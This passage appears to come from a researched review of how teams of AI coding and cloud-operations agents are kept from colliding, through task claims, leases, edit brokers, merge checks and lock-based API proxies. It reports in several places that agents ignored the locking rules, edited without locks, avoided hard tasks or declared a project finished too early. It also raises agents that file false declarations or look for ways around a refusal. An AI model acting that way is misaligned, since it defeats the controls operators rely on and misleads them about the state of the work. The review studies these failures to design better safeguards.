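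Carlini solved this by dividing the task. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault was in the selected files, and the test could recompile some of them with GCC to narrow the search. Agents with different selections found different bugs and could work in parallel again. Finding pairs of files that worked separately but failed together took a further search.

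Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had less success with claims when its agents tried to build a web browser. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents had equal roles and recorded their tasks in one shared file, which they had to lock before editing. Twenty agents achieved only as much as two or three would have, because they spent most of their time waiting. They held locks too long, forgot to release them, tried to take locks they already had, and sometimes edited the file without locking it. Lin adds in a longer account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, that more prompting didn't help.

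The difference may be partly due to what the agents locked. Carlini's agents created a separate file for each task, so a claim on one task didn't delay work on another, whereas Cursor's lock covered the whole list.

Cursor then tried optimistic concurrency control, which was more robust and reduced the waiting, but agents still avoided difficult tasks in favour of small, safe changes. None took responsibility for the whole project. A system of claims can record which agent is doing a task, but it doesn't ensure that any agent takes the hard ones.

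### Grite: task records inside Git

The tool that Sarkar built to record agents' activity before a pull request also lets them claim tasks. It is called Grite, and Neul Labs' *Grite* describes it as an issue tracker for both agents and people. It stores its records in Git refs, which are names that point to saved data. (A branch is also a ref.) The records therefore travel with the repository without appearing among the project's files, and the agents need no central server. An agent uses it as follows:

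1. The agent fetches the latest records and looks for a task that nobody has finished.
2. It requests a lease on the task. In Grite's source code, each lease is a ref that points to a commit containing the details.
3. If another agent holds the lease, the request fails and the agent backs off. Otherwise it starts work and renews the lease as needed.
4. It adds events to a log, such as a comment or a change of status, each with the agent's identity and the time. An event's ID is a fingerprint of its contents, so any later alteration is detectable.
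5. It releases the lease and synchronises its log with the other copies.

Grite combines the logs by fixed rules. It keeps every comment, and if two agents add different labels to a task, it keeps both. For a field that can have only one value, such as the title, it uses the latest entry. Any two copies with the same events therefore show the same state. In a tracker that stores each task as an ordinary file, one agent's label can disappear in a lost update.

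Sarkar compared three arrangements with 2 to 32 scripted agents, whose tasks were abstract items that involved no code. The results for 32 agents were:

| Arrangement | Completions that repeated a finished task | Overwrites in task records | Different tasks completed per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 78% | 410 | 2.33 |
| Leases only | 64% | 138 | 3.84 |
| Leases and a shared record of finished tasks | 0% | 48 | 8.00 |

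Leases alone did not prevent most of the duplicated work because an agent releases its lease when it finishes. Another agent with no record of the completed work can then take the lease and repeat the task. Agents in the compiler project also removed their claims when they finished, but other agents could see from the code and tests that the work was done.

Sarkar then searched the logs of a separate, more crowded run for failures. With leases only, agents repeated finished tasks 180 times, compared with 36 times without coordination. Overwrites rose from 104 to 192, and there were 128 cases of starvation, in which an agent was refused repeatedly. When agents also used the shared record, repeats fell to zero, and starvation and overwrites fell to 12 cases each. Starvation and overwritten task records leave no trace in pull requests, and repeated work leaves only a partial one.

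Leases reduced overwrites in the first experiment but increased them in the crowded run. Sarkar cautions against comparing counts between the two, but the reversal suggests that the effect of leases alone depends heavily on the conditions. Adding a record of finished work consistently helped. It is unknown how much it would help real agents, since they can often recognise finished work by reading the code and may ignore the record.

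### Before a write: ATM

Agents with different tasks may still need to change the same file. *ATM* (Huang, 2026) presents a system for agents that share one set of files on the same machine or server. Each agent declares what it intends to read and change, and a program called the broker compares this with the other agents' declarations. A second program, the steward, then makes the approved edits, so agents don't write to shared files directly.

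The broker uses fixed rules rather than a language model. It divides files into "atoms", such as functions in a program or records in a configuration file. If a file has not been divided yet, the broker creates temporary atoms around the affected lines.

Suppose that agent A wants to change the function `deliveryFee` in an online shop's file `checkout.js`, while agent B wants to change `applyDiscount` in the same file. In this invented example, the decision would go like this:

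1. **Do both agents want to change the same function?** They don't. If they did, the broker would block the second edit but save it for review or a later attempt.
2. **Do they both affect another shared item, such as a generated file?** They don't. If they did, the broker would block one edit or put the two in order.
3. **Does either agent rely on something the other will change?** Neither has declared this. If B had declared that it reads `deliveryFee`, its edit would have to wait for A's.
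4. **Are the edits in separate parts of the file?** They are, so another program combines them into one edit. If the agents were changing unrelated files, both edits could simply go ahead.
5. **Has the file changed since the broker's decision?** The steward compares fingerprints of the two versions. If they match, it writes the combined edit and runs the project's checks. Otherwise it holds the edit back.

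Huang documents a real case like this, in which agents from two vendors changed separate parts of one file in ATM's own code and the combined edit passed its checks. In a second case, the broker wrongly approved two edits to run in parallel, and the conflict was stopped only by a later check, when the edits were being written. In a third, the broker blocked overlapping edits and suggested how to divide the code more finely.

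Huang also tested ATM on 20 scripted scenarios, and its decisions matched the expected ones in all 42 comparisons. This mainly shows that the program follows its intended rules, since the scenarios were part of the same project and the tests used no language model. In a related comparison with simpler policies, two unsafe edits passed as safe, and ATM delayed edits unnecessarily in four cases.

In the analysis, removing temporary atoms from the system resulted in eight more unsafe approvals and nine fewer successful outcomes. Removing the final whole-file lock resulted in two fewer successes but no additional unsafe approvals. The broker added almost no delay, making 95% of its decisions in less than 0.03 milliseconds. The steward's work took no more than about 0.3 seconds in 95% of cases, but its checks were much lighter than a full test suite.

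An outside project used ATM for 37 tasks over three weeks. ATM blocked two edits outside an agent's assigned scope, and checks after writing caught three more errors. The project recovered from every error in ATM's approval process. But the trial had no comparison group and didn't measure how well ATM handles simultaneous edits to one file. Huang claims only that the approach is feasible, not that it works better than the alternatives.

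### Before a merge: checking the riskiest pairs

Git can test whether two finished branches conflict, but the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of branches. Subramanian and colleagues therefore tried using predictions to choose which pairs to check first. Git's test still determines whether a pair conflicts, so a wrong prediction can't cause a conflicting pair to be classed as safe to merge.

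Their main model uses 12 measures, including the age of the branches and the number of files that both requests changed. It also considers the branches' histories, because nearly half of the conflicts in their data involved requests with no changed file in common. The researchers trained the model on 218 pairs of agent pull requests and tested it on 497 pairs from other repositories, of which 117 conflicted. Their percentages imply these counts:

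| Pairs checked, riskiest first | Conflicts found | False alarms | Conflicts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (10%) | 38 | 12 | 79 |
| 100 (20%) | 68 | 32 | 49 |
| 166 (33.3%) | 95 | 71 | 22 |
| 249 (50%) | 113 | 136 | 4 |

At one-third of the pairs, the method found 81.2% of the conflicts, but 42.8% of its warnings were false alarms. A false alarm causes only an unnecessary check, whereas a missed conflict stays hidden until somebody tries to merge the branches.

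A much simpler rule, which checks only whether any file was changed in both branches' histories, did almost as well. Given one conflicting pair and one clean pair at random, the simple rule ranked them correctly about 87.7% of the time and the 12-measure model 88.2%. Claude Haiku 4.5, which received lists of the files each request changed but no branch histories, detected 92.0% of the conflicts where the requests had a file in common, but only two of the 79 where they didn't.

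Predicting textual conflicts may not be worthwhile when Git can check for them so quickly. Git took a median of 0.02 seconds per pair, a rate at which it could check all 497 in about ten seconds. Subramanian and colleagues recommend checking every pair when the check is this fast. Prediction would save more time if each check required building the program and running its tests. At 20 minutes per pair, testing all 497 would take about 166 hours of machine time, and testing the riskiest third would take about 55. However, the researchers haven't shown that their model can predict failed tests, because they trained it only on textual conflicts.

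### Agents that ignore the rules

The tools differ in how much they depend on agents' cooperation, and none reliably detects semantic conflicts.

| Tool | Tested with | If an agent ignores it | Semantic conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims in the compiler project | Real agents on one project | Two agents may do the same task | Found only by tests |
| Grite | Scripts on artificial tasks | The agent can work without a lease | Not checked |
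| ATM | Scripts and a few real cases | The broker may approve an unsafe edit | Some declared dependencies delay an edit; tests may find others |
| Risk-ranked merge checks | Past pull requests by real agents | The check still works on submitted branches | Not checked |

The clearest evidence about compliance comes from Cursor's trials, in which agents broke the locking rules even after further prompting. Grite's leases are only advisory. Its log could reveal an agent that ignored them, but Sarkar hasn't yet measured how often this happens. ATM is stricter because the steward makes the shared edits, but the broker still relies on honest and complete declarations. ATM contained all five faulty or hostile cases that Huang tested, though Huang says these don't prove it is safe against every false declaration. A company using ATM would also have to stop agents from writing to the shared files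 directly.

Another approach is to observe what agents do instead of relying on their reports. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) describes Nerveplane, a program that repeatedly checks each agent's working directory for changed files. It then notifies any agents the change may affect, including those in other repositories that use the same interface. This approach works even if an agent doesn't report its work, but it can detect an edit only after the agent has made it.

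Semantic conflicts are difficult even for an agent that follows every rule. In the earlier example of the switch from cents to dollars, the agent adding the new page could tell ATM that it relies on `deliveryFee`, and the broker would make its edit wait. But if ATM then applied the saved edit unchanged, the new page would still send cents. Either the agent has to reconsider its edit, or a test has to catch the mistake.

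Tests were also the main protection in the compiler project. Near the end, agents frequently broke existing features when they added new ones, so Carlini introduced stricter automated checks for new commits.

### A central planner or decentralised work

After its trials with equal agents, Cursor introduced a planner. In the first version, the planner wrote a complete plan, an "executor" agent gave tasks to workers, and a judge decided whether another round was needed. This solved many of the coordination problems, but each round had to wait for the slowest worker, and the plan couldn't adapt to new discoveries. Cursor then combined planning and execution in one agent, but that agent had too many jobs and sometimes stopped delegating, did the work itself or declared the project finished too early.

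In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole project but writes no code. It can assign part of the project to a sub-planner, which can divide its part again. Each worker receives a task, works on its own copy of the repository and reports back to the planner that requested the task. Workers don't communicate with each other. Lin reports that this system ran for a week without intervention and reached about 1,000 commits per hour.

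Planning was centralized, but workers resolved their own merge conflicts. Cursor had tried an integrator agent that checked and combined everyone's work, but removed it because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. Cursor also stopped requiring every commit to be free of errors, because a single small mistake could hold up the whole system while many agents tried to fix it at once. Lin suggests keeping a separate release branch, where an agent regularly fixes the remaining errors.

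A company that needs its main branch to work at all times may not accept this compromise, but the usual safeguards would be hard to run at such speeds. If tests took 20 minutes, a merge queue receiving 1,000 commits per hour would have to test about 333 versions at once or group many commits into each test.

Cursor's experience supports using a planner for a large project with a single goal. It wasn't a controlled comparison, though, because the team changed prompts and instructions as well as the agents' roles, and Lin gives no conflict rates for the different designs. The compiler project succeeded without a planner agent, but Carlini did some of a planner's work by dividing the kernel problem and giving several agents special roles, such as removing duplicate code. Some experimental evidence also supports central direction. In CooperBench, a lead agent with shared notes and a task list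 did better than two equal agents. Mediratta and colleagues found that messages between equals helped much less in ParallACT, where they raised the average success of three open-weight models on contradictory instances from 19% to 24%.

A planner can separate tasks only if it can predict where they will overlap, which is hard to do from descriptions. Subramanian and colleagues asked a language model to predict from pull requests' titles and descriptions whether two requests would change the same file. Given one pair that would and one that wouldn't, the model rated the overlapping pair as more likely to overlap about 70% of the time. Adding timing and other information raised this to 74%.

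In their simulation of 97 repositories, running every request one at a time prevented all overlaps but increased the median time to finish by 167%. A scheduler with perfect knowledge of the overlaps also prevented them all, but increased the time by only 33%. One that relied on predictions prevented a median of 92% of overlaps and increased the time by 65%. The simulation assumed agents wouldn't change their work in response to a delay. It also counted any two edits to the same file as an overlap, even if they would have merged cleanly, so some of the delays were probably unnecessary.

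Central direction can also spread a mistake widely. The first version of Cursor's browser had a design that couldn't grow into a full browser, and Lin blames the original instructions. When hundreds of agents follow the same plan, such an error can waste a lot of work before anyone notices it.

A planner also needs authority over the agents it directs. Cursor and Carlini each had this authority because all their agents worked for one principal. If several developers run agents on the same repository, each developer could have a planner and require it to post its task claims in a shared record such as Grite's. The planners could then avoid tasks already under way, but none could make another developer's agent give up its task.

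## Coordination of agents that change cloud infrastructure

Cursor's workers could edit the same browser's code at once because Git kept their unfinished changes apart until they merged them. An agent that changes a cloud account usually works on the only copy. If it deletes a network route, traffic on that route stops immediately, with no later merge where someone might notice that another agent needed the route. Mraz and colleagues note that Git gives coding agents staging, all-or-nothing commits and easy rollback, while agents that respond to incidents have nothing similar.

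Infrastructure as code restores some of this protection, because a change to the files can go through a pull request first. But engineers often bypass the files. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) gives three typical reasons, based on interviews at a major cloud provider: engineers need to fix an outage quickly, try out settings, or turn on extra logging while they look for a fault. An agent responding to an outage has the same reasons to call the provider's API directly.

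Agents can seldom work on private copies of a live system because, as Lyu and colleagues note, merging two versions of a running Kubernetes cluster has no clear meaning. This makes the ability to undo changes more important. In their system, CoAgent, every tool that changes something first saves the data needed to reverse the change, then makes it, and keeps a script that can restore the earlier state. The tool saves first because a deleted database no longer contains the data needed to rebuild it. An agent built such tools for a test cluster and found a working reversal for all 12 tools that made changes. CoAgent also puts agents in a fixed order and delays emails and payments, which can't be reversed, until every earlier agent has finished.

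*STRATUS*, a system of operations agents, also returns to a safe state when a repair fails. According to *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), the system's success rate on two benchmarks was at least 1.5 times that of earlier agents. However, restoring settings doesn't undo the consequences of changing them, such as the orders that customers failed to place while a route was missing.

### One agent deletes a machine while another replaces it

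In an example from Li and colleagues, two agents work on the same virtual machine without knowing about each other. Agent A has to delete it permanently. Agent B has to replace it, which means deleting it and then creating a new one. The result depends on whose deletion reaches the provider first:

| Step | B's deletion arrives first | A's deletion arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B deletes the machine | A deletes the machine |
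| 2 | A's deletion fails because the machine no longer exists | B's deletion fails because the machine no longer exists |
| 3 | B creates the replacement | B sees that the machine has gone and creates the replacement |
| 4 | A retries and deletes the replacement | A has already finished |
| Result | No machine, so B's intent is lost | A running machine, so A's intent is lost |

Every successful call is valid when the provider carries it out. The provider has no record that A's goal is to have no machine and B's is to have a new one, and nobody has decided which goal should take priority. The error in step 2 shows that the machine is gone, but not that another session removed it or what that session will do next.

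The first order also depends on A retrying after the machine is gone. Many scripts would treat "not found" as success and stop. A could also identify the machine by its unique ID, so that a retry couldn't affect the replacement. Either change would make the result predictable, but B's replacement would then always remain, and A's principal might keep paying for a machine that should no longer exist.

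### How CloudWeaver handles a request

Li and colleagues are building a prototype called CloudWeaver to detect such conflicts before they reach the provider. It sits between the provider's API and the tools that people and agents use. It keeps a global graph of the cloud account, in which each resource is a node and each relationship, such as a disk's attachment to a machine, is a link. The graph also records who owns each resource, its current status and the intent behind past changes.

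Each session sees only its own view, which contains its private resources and those that others have explicitly shared with it. The view is a filtered part of the global graph, not a separate copy, so CloudWeaver can update it when the account changes. Suppose a session asks to create a machine in a subnet:

1. CloudWeaver checks the request against the session's view. If the session has no access to the subnet, for example, the request fails here.
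2. It works out how the request would change the global graph. The new machine needs a network interface, an address from the subnet and some of the region's processor quota.
3. It lists the locks and capacity that the request needs. This planning uses a snapshot of the graph, so other sessions can plan at the same time.
4. Just before committing, it checks the plan against the current graph, takes the locks and reserves the capacity.
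5. If all of this succeeds, it forwards the request to the provider. Otherwise, it rejects the request, queues it or tries again, depending on the company's policy. The agent receives a conflict report that names the resources involved and the intent of the session blocking it.
6. When the provider replies, CloudWeaver updates the graph and the affected views. If the operation failed, it also gives back the reserved capacity.

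The check in step 4 guards against the kind of stale reading that caused the DynamoDB outage. It also lets CloudWeaver do most of the planning without holding locks.

The locks work at several levels. A request takes an exclusive lock on whatever it changes, and an "intention" lock on everything that contains it. An intention lock announces that a session is changing something further down. Two intention locks on the same resource are compatible, but an exclusive lock is incompatible with both kinds:

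| Request | Virtual network | Subnet | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create machine 1 | Intention | Intention | Exclusive |
| Create machine 2 | Intention | Intention | Exclusive, on a different machine |
| Delete the subnet | Intention | Exclusive | Covered by the subnet's lock |

Two sessions can therefore create machines in the same subnet at the same time, but neither can do so while a third session deletes the subnet. If sessions locked only the machines, CloudWeaver would miss this conflict, because a machine and a subnet are different objects. Terraform's state lock would also miss it if the session creating a machine or the one deleting the subnet worked outside Terraform.

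Each transaction covers a single API operation, so an agent doesn't hold locks while its model generates the next step. This avoids much of the waiting that Lyu and colleagues observed when agents kept their locks for an entire task. Li and colleagues also report a formal proof that the protocol can't deadlock.

### Reservations for shared capacity

A lock on a quota would make sessions wait unnecessarily, because several can usually draw on it at once. CloudWeaver instead reserves a share for each request, and admits a request only if:

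capacity in use + capacity reserved + capacity requested ≤ limit

Suppose a region has a quota of 100 processors, of which 80 are in use. Sessions A and B each request 8, and CloudWeaver can admit both immediately, which brings the total to 96. Session C then requests another 8, which can't go ahead because the total would be 104. If A's machine fails to start, its 8 processors become available again and C can have them. The same rule applies to addresses in a subnet, or to a disk that only two machines may share.

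Reservations could also prevent some conflicts that don't involve a provider's quota. *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of a service that runs on three nodes (machines in a cluster) and needs at least two. Two agents each have approval to drain a different node (take it out of active service). Either approval is reasonable while all three nodes are healthy, but if both agents go ahead, only one node remains. Separate locks on the two nodes wouldn't prevent this.

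The service has one node to spare, so the first agent could reserve it and the second could wait until the node returned. He and Yu conclude that agents need shared reservations for such cases, and that the system must check availability and drain the node in a single step. They haven't tested this. CloudWeaver's reservations have the right form, but Li and colleagues describe them only for limits such as quotas, addresses and disk attachments. Somebody would have to add the service's two-node requirement to CloudWeaver.

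### What the conflict report may leave out

CloudWeaver would handle the subnet example better than the example of the replaced machine. B's replacement takes two API operations, a deletion and a creation, so it becomes two transactions. Nothing in the published design keeps the machine locked between them. A's request could arrive in that gap, or after the replacement is running.

The report also depends on what information CloudWeaver has about B's intent. CloudWeaver interprets each session's API calls, but B's first call is an ordinary deletion, and from that call alone A and B appear to have the same goal. B would need to declare its goal for CloudWeaver to identify at that point that B plans to create a new machine. Li and colleagues propose a future interface where agents could declare their goals and submit several steps for approval together. Even then, the company would have to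 set a rule or name a person to decide whether the machine should exist.

### The Azure test

Li and colleagues tested CloudWeaver with six operations on Azure from three sessions. Session A created a resource group (a container for related resources) and a virtual network. Session C did the same separately. Sessions A and B then each added a subnet to A's network. The researchers compared three ways of running the operations:

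| Method | Total time | Operations completed |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 33.03 s | 6 of 6 |
| Unrestricted parallel execution | 18.33 s | 5 of 6 |
| CloudWeaver | 25.55 s | 6 of 6 |

Under unrestricted parallel execution, both subnet requests reached Azure at the same time. The subnets were different and could coexist, but Azure allows only one such change to a virtual network at a time, so it rejected one request. CloudWeaver ran the two in sequence while C's work ran in parallel. This took 22.6% less time than running everything in sequence.

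The test shows that the mechanism can work on a real cloud, but six operations are far too few to estimate how much time it would save a company. The comparison also omits an obvious alternative, resending the rejected request. If the retry had taken less than about 7.2 seconds, unrestricted execution would have completed all six operations sooner than CloudWeaver.

More importantly, the test used a fixed list of API calls, so it doesn't show whether agents understand a conflict report or change their plans after reading one. All six operations could succeed, so the test didn't cover incompatible goals either. CloudWeaver's main advantage over retrying should appear in cases like the deleted machine, where a retry makes matters worse, but the researchers haven't reported testing such a case.

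### Separate workspaces

A company can avoid some conflicts without a new system by dividing its infrastructure into separately managed workspaces. This works best when the divisions are stable and few resources cross them. But an agent session may last an hour and fix one fault that affects the network, a database and several services. Li and colleagues argue that such short-lived tasks fit poorly into boundaries designed for permanent teams. Two sessions can also conflict inside one workspace.

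Giving agents separate areas to write to doesn't protect what they read, either. In the canary case described earlier, the two agents never changed the same object, but the canary received the faulty version.

### Repairing drift afterwards

Another approach is to let people and agents make changes directly, then update the infrastructure files to match. Without this step, Terraform may reverse an emergency repair the next time someone applies the files. It also can't detect new resources created outside Terraform. Yang and colleagues built NSync, which finds both kinds of change in the provider's log of API calls.

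NSync first removes calls that only read information, along with failed attempts that someone later repeated successfully. A language model labels the remaining calls as creating, deleting, updating, attaching or detaching a resource. NSync then discards changes that were later reversed, such as attaching a disk and then detaching it, because they don't require edits to the files. An agent edits the files to reflect the remaining changes and checks the result with read-only tools, because testing the edit on the live account could cause damage. It also keeps notes from successful repairs to use in later ones.

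The researchers tested NSync on 372 cases of drift in five public Terraform projects with 47 to 1,930 resources each. All the agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an old model by late 2026, and all the tests ran on AWS.

| | General-purpose agent | NSync |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on a single attempt | 49% | 80% |
| At least one correct result in three attempts | 71% | 97% |

The 80% success rate for a single attempt is a better guide to unattended use than the 97% for three attempts. The researchers had the correct configuration and could tell which of the three attempts matched it, but a company would have to work this out for itself. Much of the improvement came from a tool that lists only the resources that have drifted. On one project, removing it lowered success over three attempts from 98% to 60%. The general-purpose agent relied on Terraform's own output, which proposes to undo the outside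 changes, and it sometimes concluded that it should undo them.

NSync treats every outside change as one to keep, which is a more basic limitation for coordinating agents. Yang and colleagues leave separating wanted from unwanted changes to future work. If a DevOps agent reopened port 8080 and exposed the administration page, NSync would add the open port to the files as the intended state. In the example of the two agents and one machine, it would record whichever result it found, without determining which agent's change should have been kept.

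### Coordination by the infrastructure or by the agents

Li and colleagues argue that coordination belongs in the infrastructure. An agent plans from the information and error messages it receives, so even a better model can't detect a session that leaves no trace in them. Asking agents to guess what others are doing adds the language model's uncertainty to that of an incomplete record. Mraz and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about systems of agents in general, describing coordination as a property "of the system, not of the model". They expect better models to make coordination more urgent, because companies will trust them with longer tasks, more parallel work and more consequential changes.

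Anthropic agrees that neither greater intelligence nor training each agent to behave well individually is enough to produce coordination. But it wants changes to both the agents and the systems around them. According to its August report, models understand in the abstract that other parties have their own interests, but aren't disposed to act on this unprompted. Anthropic calls for environments that put agents under the kind of social pressure that shaped human cooperation. It also calls for new versions of institutions such as courts, reputation and peer review, which catch misplaced trust without requiring each person to be a better judge.

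The two positions therefore differ mainly in how much a well-designed system can leave to the agents' judgement. The machine example supports Li and colleagues on one point. When B's deletion fails, even a very careful agent can't tell from the error that A wanted the machine gone for good, so it needs another source for that information.

But an agent that receives the information still has to use it well, rather than look for a way around CloudWeaver's refusal. In Anthropic's migration experiment, the agents eventually learned that their instructions conflicted, and what happened next depended heavily on the model. CloudWeaver detects only the conflicts that its rules describe, and someone has to write those rules for each provider.

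CoAgent combines the two approaches: the system sends the notices, and the agents decide how to respond. On the ten pairs of conflicting tasks, agents with no coordination produced a correct result in 13% of trials, while agents with CoAgent came within about five percentage points of the success rate of agents working one at a time. This is good evidence that agents can repair their own work once they have the right facts, at least when both tasks can succeed. A notice may be enough for changes that are easy to reverse, but a system that can refuse the request seems safer when an agent tries to delete a database, because one mistake could be permanent.

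Cloud providers could make either approach easier. Mraz and colleagues propose that they offer:

- a task ID on every request, so that a company can reverse all the effects of one task together;
- tentative changes that take effect only after confirmation;
- changes that fail if something the agent relied on has since changed;
- a label on each operation that states whether and how a client can reverse it;
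- cheap private copies of resources, with a merge step that reveals conflicts.

The third proposal would help with the earlier script that removed a service's password because a port was closed, since the provider could reject the change if someone had reopened the port. Tentative changes are harder to arrange because an agent's task can last hours. A machine waiting for confirmation might use quota that others need, while a short time limit could cancel legitimate work.

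There is little evidence from ordinary operations to settle the dispute. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* lists four operations-agent systems in production, one of which assisted with more than 3,000 incidents in a year. The operator that built each system also reported its results, which cover speed and accuracy but not interference between sessions. A more direct test would give agents incompatible cloud tasks and compare how they respond to ordinary error messages and to reports that include the other session's intent. Repeating the test with several models would show how much of any difference comes from the information and how much from the agents' willingness to act on it.
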